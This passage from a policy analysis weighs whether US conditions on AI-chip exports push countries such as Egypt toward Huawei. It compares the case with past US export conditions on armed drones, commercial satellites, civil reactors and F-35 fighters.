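There is also no sign that Egypt won easier conditions. BIS moved the UAE to a list of close partners in July, but Egyptian buyers still need licences. Adeli describes Egypt as caught between two American approaches, because it was never going to be in the top group of trusted partners and has not negotiated its own terms as the UAE did. Egypt has far less money than the UAE to invest in America, and a bid from Huawei gives it much less bargaining power than that money would.

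Egypt may not intend to choose between US and Chinese suppliers. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes Egypt's foreign policy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", and the Carnegie Endowment finds that neither Cairo nor Beijing wants an exclusive relationship. The government could give its police and army a Huawei system while businesses rent Nvidia chips from Vodafone. Huawei would gain a sale, but the United States would lose one only if it had been willing to supply the police and army.

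Such a split would not free Egypt from foreign control. Mohamed Magdy, a cybersecurity consultant interviewed by Alhurra, points out that keeping servers in the country does not give it control over their software, encryption keys or updates. A government that rejects an American location check to avoid foreign control should ask Huawei for access to its software, encryption keys and updates.

### Loans and membership instead of looser rules

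The Trump administration's main answer to the displacement argument is to make the American offer more attractive. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. It works as follows:

1. American companies form a consortium and propose a complete stack for export, from chips and networking to models, security and applications.
2. The proposal names the target countries, the companies that will own and run the data centres, and the federal help that the consortium wants.
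3. The Commerce Department, together with other agencies, selects proposals as priorities.
4. The selected consortia can receive government loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support.

The order also requires every proposal to comply with US export controls, so the programme keeps safeguard conditions in place and compensates buyers for them. In the earlier formula, each dollar of subsidy that reaches the buyer raises its acceptance limit by a dollar. If a federal guarantee let an Egyptian project borrow $200 million at 5% instead of 9%, the project would save $8 million in interest in the first year, probably far more than a location check would cost.

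The approach suits Egypt's needs, but theCUBE Research reports that the programme had not led to any deals by September 2026. When Huawei submitted a detailed plan with a delivery date, the State Department had to start by phoning companies. Money alone will not be enough. A $1 billion Microsoft data centre in Kenya, which the Biden administration had promoted as a model for Africa, failed in May because it did not have enough electricity.

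Washington also offers membership of Pax Silica, but joining does not guarantee easier access to chips. Singapore was one of the first countries to sign the group's declaration, in December 2025, and BIS still added it to the licensing list eleven months later. The group has also yet to show that it can change a country's choice of supplier. India had restricted Huawei before it joined, and the Emirati company G42 had dropped Huawei before the UAE joined.

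The inducement with the clearest result, the UAE's July exemption, came from direct negotiation between two governments instead.

### Why a threat can work without a sale

Huawei can affect American terms without delivering a chip, because Washington cares about more than the sale it might lose. In the earlier bargaining example, the US government got nothing if talks failed, and the two sides agreed on conditions that cost the buyer $1 billion. Suppose that the buyer would now go to Huawei after a failure, and that Washington sees a Huawei data centre in that country as a loss of $400 million. A deal with conditions costing *k* billion dollars then leaves the government *k* + 0.4 billion better off than failure does. Huawei's offer is so poor that it is worth almost nothing to the buyer, whose own gain from a deal is still 2 − *k* billion. The Nash product becomes

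(2 − *k*) × (*k* + 0.4)

This effect is largest when *k* is 0.8. The burden of the conditions then falls by $200 million, even though Huawei sells nothing and its offer barely improves the buyer's alternative. The result holds only if Washington believes the buyer might go to Huawei, because officials who think Huawei cannot deliver have no reason to ease the conditions.

American officials have often taken seriously the possibility that buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Sacks defended a looser policy by citing even Malaysia's announcement, which was soon withdrawn, and a small Huawei bid in Egypt was enough to prompt the State Department to act.

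This makes the displacement argument hard to test from sales alone. If Washington eases its terms whenever Huawei appears, buyers will stay with American suppliers and Huawei's exports will remain near zero. Supporters of the argument can then say the easing prevented a loss, while critics can say buyers would have stayed anyway. The UAE case offers some support for the critics' view, because G42 gave up Huawei equipment in 2023, well before Washington offered it generous terms.

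Rewarding countries that attract a Huawei bid also encourages others to invite one, because their ministers could reasonably conclude that a Chinese proposal is the quickest way to get the State Department's attention. theCUBE Research lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam and Morocco as considering deals like Egypt's, although it does not give evidence for each.

### What would confirm or refute the argument

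An order for Huawei's Ascend chips would confirm the argument only if the buyer could have bought American chips on stated conditions, rejected those conditions, and then received the Ascend chips in useful numbers.

The November 2026 rule has created a better test, because it tightened terms in some countries but not in their neighbours. Brazilian buyers now need licences that Mexican and Chilean buyers do not, and Huawei is considering Ascend for its cloud across the region. If conditions drive buyers away, Ascend use should grow faster in Brazil than in Mexico and Chile over the next two years. If it grows equally in all three, the more likely causes are price, finance or a shortage of Nvidia chips. The comparison has to include computing that customers rent from Huawei, since a count of exported chips would miss it. The comparison will still be imperfect, because BIS chose the countries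 for their risk of diversion and some of them already had closer business ties with China.

Evidence against the argument that US conditions push buyers toward Chinese suppliers would have to come from a period when Huawei has chips to spare. Huawei's low exports in 2026 mainly show that it has none to spare. If it could deliver 100,000 good chips in 2028 and buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia still chose Nvidia chips with location checks, the argument would be wrong about the countries most important to it.

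Egypt's decision will be useful evidence only if the government explains it. If Egypt rejected an American bid because of its licence terms, a win for Huawei would support the argument that US conditions push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. If Egypt chose Huawei for its credit, the win would support the case for cheaper loans. If no American company had bid, the win would not be evidence about the effect of conditions.

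## What happened when the United States attached conditions to drones, satellites, reactors and fighter jets?

Foreign buyers have faced similar choices over other American technology. Gulf governments were among the buyers in three of the four cases below, and all four cases lasted long enough to show whether buyers left and whether Washington kept its terms.

### Armed drones

For years the United States refused most requests for armed drones because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 35-country agreement from 1987. Its main purpose is to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but it also covers drones. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

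By 2017 only France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had bought American drones that were armed or could be armed, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The UAE had bought the Predator XP, a version that cannot carry weapons. When Jordan asked for the same model in 2015, the Obama administration refused without specifying why, according to the Middle East Institute.

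Buyers could turn to Chinese drones instead. The Washington Times (2018) cited an estimate of $8 million for China's CH-5, less than half the price of the US Reaper. Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense* adds that Chinese drones arrived sooner, with easier financing and few political conditions. But they were not as good, and Jordan later tried to sell its CH-4s, while Iraq had trouble keeping its own flying.

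Some countries that could not buy American drones bought Chinese ones instead. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* cites a report that China sold its two advanced drone models to at least nine countries, including Jordan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, after export rules had blocked American and Israeli sales to those three. By April 2020, Chinese Wing Loong or CH drones were also in service in Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia and Iraq, according to Janes (2020), a defence publisher.

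Most of these buyers had not rejected American conditions, because they could not get an armed American drone on any terms. Their purchases therefore support the displacement argument less than they first appear to. The UAE's purchases come closest to testing a condition, since it could buy an American drone if it accepted an unarmed one. It did, and then bought armed drones from China.

Washington loosened its drone export policy in stages. Twenty-two House members from both parties urged President Trump in 2017 to approve armed drone sales to Jordan and the UAE. His administration let manufacturers sell directly to more customers in 2018 and reinterpreted the missile agreement in 2020. In September 2025, Washington began to treat large drones like fighter jets instead of missiles, according to China Daily (2025). That made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had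 requested that spring.

The Mitchell Institute (2021), which promotes American air power, had warned that China's sales could become a lasting strategic advantage because drones stay in service for decades. The Saudi request suggests that the advantage was weaker than that, since Saudi Arabia had flown Chinese drones for years and still wanted American ones in large numbers. So did the UAE, which agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.97 billion for 18 MQ-9Bs, according to the UAE Embassy's *Statement on Letters of Agreement for UAE Defense Package* (2021). That is $165 million each, presumably including much support equipment, or about 20 times the estimated price of a Chinese CH-5.

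### Commercial satellites

Until 1999 the Commerce Department licensed exports of commercial communications satellites. After accusations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved the satellites to the munitions list. The State Department runs that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so television satellites now went through the same export licensing process as missiles. Customers in friendly countries could still buy these satellites, but with more paperwork and a longer wait.

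ITAR also applied to any foreign-made item that contained an ITAR-controlled item, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform*, a law firm's analysis. US policy barred China from launching satellites with American components, so one such component was enough to keep a French satellite off a Chinese rocket.

European manufacturers responded by removing the American parts. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. An operator that bought one could launch it on a Chinese rocket, and China's launch bids were as much as 40% below Western competitors' bids, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

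Some satellite buyers and parts makers moved away from American components. The Indonesian operator Indosat ordered an ITAR-free satellite, Palapa-D, for launch on a Chinese Long March rocket in 2009, as Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) reports. Europe's Eutelsat also booked a Chinese launch for a satellite without American components. Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, had bought a lot of American material before the change but then cut back because it found the licensing delays unacceptable.

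American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to CSIS. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* reports a faster fall in their share of orders for commercial communications satellites, from about 80% in the late 1990s to about 50% in 2000. Alcatel's share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

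Sources disagree about how much of this decline the controls caused. Via Satellite (2000) reported that worldwide manufacturing revenue had dropped from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and suggested it might be impossible to determine exactly how much of the American decline came from the controls. A smaller market does not by itself explain a smaller share, but a few large orders can change shares substantially in this industry. Via Satellite (2008) also blamed American companies for moving work abroad. Alcatel's ITAR-free satellite cannot explain the fall in 2000, because it went on the market two years later.

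After talking with satellite executives, The Space Review estimated American losses since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, due primarily to ITAR and including three to six contracts outside China. If the world market stayed at about $10 billion a year, losing 22 percentage points of it would mean losing $2.2 billion a year, or about $13 billion over six years. Even the high end of the estimate is less than half of that, although the executives had an incentive to blame the regulations. This comparison is rough because the figures use different definitions and the market did not stay constant, but the controls probably caused a substantial part of the decline and not all of it.

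The US government was slow to respond. In May 2011 the State and Defense departments told Congress that commercial communications satellites could be moved off the munitions list under certain conditions without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Most of these satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, but the restrictions on China remained.

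The satellite case is better evidence for the displacement argument than the drone case, because American companies were still allowed to sell to most of the customers they lost. But most of the manufacturing business went to Europe, and China gained mainly launch contracts.

### Civil reactors

A country that wants American reactors or nuclear fuel first needs a 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The United States long wanted its Gulf partners to make two promises beyond the legal minimum. One was to give up enrichment and reprocessing, which produce reactor fuel but can also produce material for a bomb. The other was to adopt the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit more sites, often at short notice.

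The UAE accepted both in 2009. Its agreement became known as the "gold standard", according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours strict controls. The UAE gave up fairly little, since it had no enrichment plant to close and could buy fuel on the world market. It chose a South Korean consortium to build its reactors, but the Korean design used American technology, so the UAE still needed US consent. Construction of the Barakah plant, the first in the Arab world, began in 2012 (Davenport, 2026, *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*).

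Saudi Arabia refused both promises for more than a decade. It invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for its first two power reactors, but in September 2026 it was still considering those bids, and it had kept talking to the United States throughout.

Washington gave way first. The two governments signed a 123 agreement in July 2026 that requires neither promise. Saudi Arabia instead accepted a narrower arrangement:

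- IAEA inspectors can visit the sites where the two countries cooperate, with 24 hours' notice, but apparently not undeclared sites elsewhere in the kingdom.
- The two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia.
- If they go ahead with transferred American technology, enrichment may not exceed 5%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. A further study could raise the limit to 20%.

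The administration sent the Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress in late August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that the agreement will take effect later that month. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could make the agreement hard to carry out. President Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords and recognise Israel, which the agreement does not require.

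The Arms Control Association, which opposes the US nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia, doubts supporters' frequent claim that Russia or China would otherwise have helped the kingdom with fewer safeguards. Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines call for the Additional Protocol or a similar regional arrangement before members export enrichment technology. Neither has supplied that technology to Saudi Arabia, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Russia also has a commercial reason to hold back, because it prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors.

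Saudi Arabia seems to have improved its terms mostly by waiting. A new US administration wanted nuclear contracts for American companies and close relations with Riyadh, and it dropped conditions that earlier administrations had insisted on. Saudi Arabia could delay its first reactor by ten years because it had plenty of oil and gas, but a data-centre company with a finished building could not wait that long for chips.

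The UAE accepted the strict terms, but under its agreement those terms should be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on an amendment. A similar clause in a chip agreement would make a government less afraid of being the first to accept location checks.

### Fighter jets

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, the UAE completed letters of agreement for $23 billion of American weapons. The weapons included up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters, worth $10.4 billion, and the 18 drones. The Biden administration reviewed the sale and decided to proceed, but wanted assurances about security and the UAE's relations with China.

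One American concern was the UAE's 2019 deal with Huawei for 5G infrastructure. US officials warned that a dense Huawei network near F-35 bases could track the aircraft and collect intelligence without the host government's knowledge, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*. The United States also wanted to restrict how and where the UAE could use the jets.

In December 2021, days before a meeting in Washington about the F-35, the UAE announced that it would buy 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is a capable aircraft but, unlike the F-35, not a stealth fighter. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted the purchase as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions.

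The UAE had already used this tactic successfully in the late 1990s, when it bought 30 French Mirage jets, asked for improvements to the American F-16, and warned that it would buy elsewhere if it did not get them. It received an F-16 more advanced than any the US Air Force was flying.

This time it failed. The UAE suspended the talks on 14 December, and an Emirati official cited "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis" (Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi, *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration*). The embassy said that the United States remained the preferred supplier and that talks might resume, but they had still not produced a deal by May 2024 (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*).

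Two differences may explain why the same move had different results. In the 1990s the UAE wanted a better radar and computer, which an American manufacturer was happy to sell, but in 2021 it wanted Washington to accept a greater risk to the secrets of America's most advanced fighter. The Washington Institute also thought the UAE had lost leverage because Biden's officials were less enthusiastic about the sale than Trump's had been.

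The United States made an exception to the Huawei condition for South Korea, which flies the F-35 and still has Huawei equipment in its networks. The Washington Institute attributes the exception to South Korea's close economic ties with China. But the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for taking delivery of a Russian air defence system.

Washington has since offered the jet to Saudi Arabia instead of reviving the Emirati sale. In September 2026 the State Department approved a sale of 48 F-35s for $24.3 billion, subject to review by Congress. In *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, Morganbesser (2026) expected opposition there. Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that American intelligence officials have again raised the issue of Chinese equipment, asking whether Riyadh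 would remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from sites and communications connected to the jets. Riyadh's answer is not public.

### Which case is most like AI chips?

| | What Washington did | Best alternative | Could the rival fill the orders? | US control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | Mostly refused | Cheaper but worse Chinese drones | Yes | Parts and support for American drones |
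| Satellites | Sold with slow licences and no Chinese launches | European satellites of similar quality | Yes | Little once in orbit |
| Reactors | Sold if the buyer gave up enrichment and accepted inspections | Russian, Chinese, French or Korean reactors | Yes for reactors, but nobody had supplied enrichment | Inspections and consent to later transfers |
| F-35 | Offered with limits on use and on Chinese equipment | French jets, good but without stealth | Yes | Software, parts and repairs |
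| AI chips | Sells with security, reporting and customer terms | Slower and scarcer Ascend chips | Only small orders | Updates and future licences |

The F-35 is the closest match to AI chips. The United States was willing to sell, the buyer objected more to the loss of sovereignty than to the price, and Huawei was part of the dispute. The jet's owner also depends on the United States for software and spare parts. An Nvidia chip creates a similar dependence, though it would keep running longer without support.

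In 2021 the UAE would not accept the American terms for the F-35. It later faced a similar demand over chips, and in December 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 promised to phase out Huawei hardware in the hope of getting American technology. A simple explanation is that the UAE had much more to lose by refusing in 2023. France could supply 80 good fighters, but nobody outside the United States could supply large numbers of good AI chips.

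That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two demands differed in other ways. G42 had to replace equipment in one company, whereas the F-35 security demands concerned a network that served the whole country. The limits on the jets would also have restricted how the UAE could fight. A location check doesn't restrict how a data centre uses its chips, so it should be easier to accept. A remote shutdown switch would be much closer to what the UAE refused.

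The comparison is also weaker because buyers replace chips much sooner than fighters. An air force keeps a fighter for decades, so a government that rejects the terms may not face the choice again for a generation. A data centre needs new chips every few years. Washington can therefore try again with a buyer that refused, but a buyer that accepted can switch to Huawei at its next purchase if Huawei has caught up by then.

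The satellites are a better guide to that later period. American companies can lose customers because of slow licences and rules about components when a rival has a good product and the capacity to build it. This can take years. Alcatel needed about three years to bring an ITAR-free satellite to market, and American companies were still losing ground when the State and Defense departments reconsidered the controls. If the November 2026 rule had a similar effect on chips, sales figures for 2027 might not show it.

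A European company could escape the satellite rules by buying non-American parts, but a chip designer cannot do that as easily because the foreign direct product rule also covers chips made with American equipment. The main supplier trying to build an independent system is Chinese, so lost chip sales are more likely to go to China than lost satellite sales were.

Drones are the weakest comparison, though people often cite them as a warning. Washington mostly refused to sell them, and Chinese factories could build as many as foreign air forces ordered. Huawei cannot yet do that with Ascend chips. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have returned to American drones, which is encouraging for Washington, but chip buyers may not do the same. Programs that one customer writes for Ascend can be useful to others, whereas one air force's use of China's Wing Loong drones does not make them better for the next.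 A country that built its government services on Ascend could also find it harder to return to American chips.

The reactor case differs from the chip case because Russia and China had accepted guidelines similar to the American ones for exports of enrichment technology, and an international agency carried out the inspections. Saudi Arabia could find another company to build its reactors, but it could not easily find a supplier of enrichment technology whose government rejected the conditions altogether. Huawei is under no comparable agreement about AI chips, so it can offer a buyer chips without a location check whenever it has some to spare.
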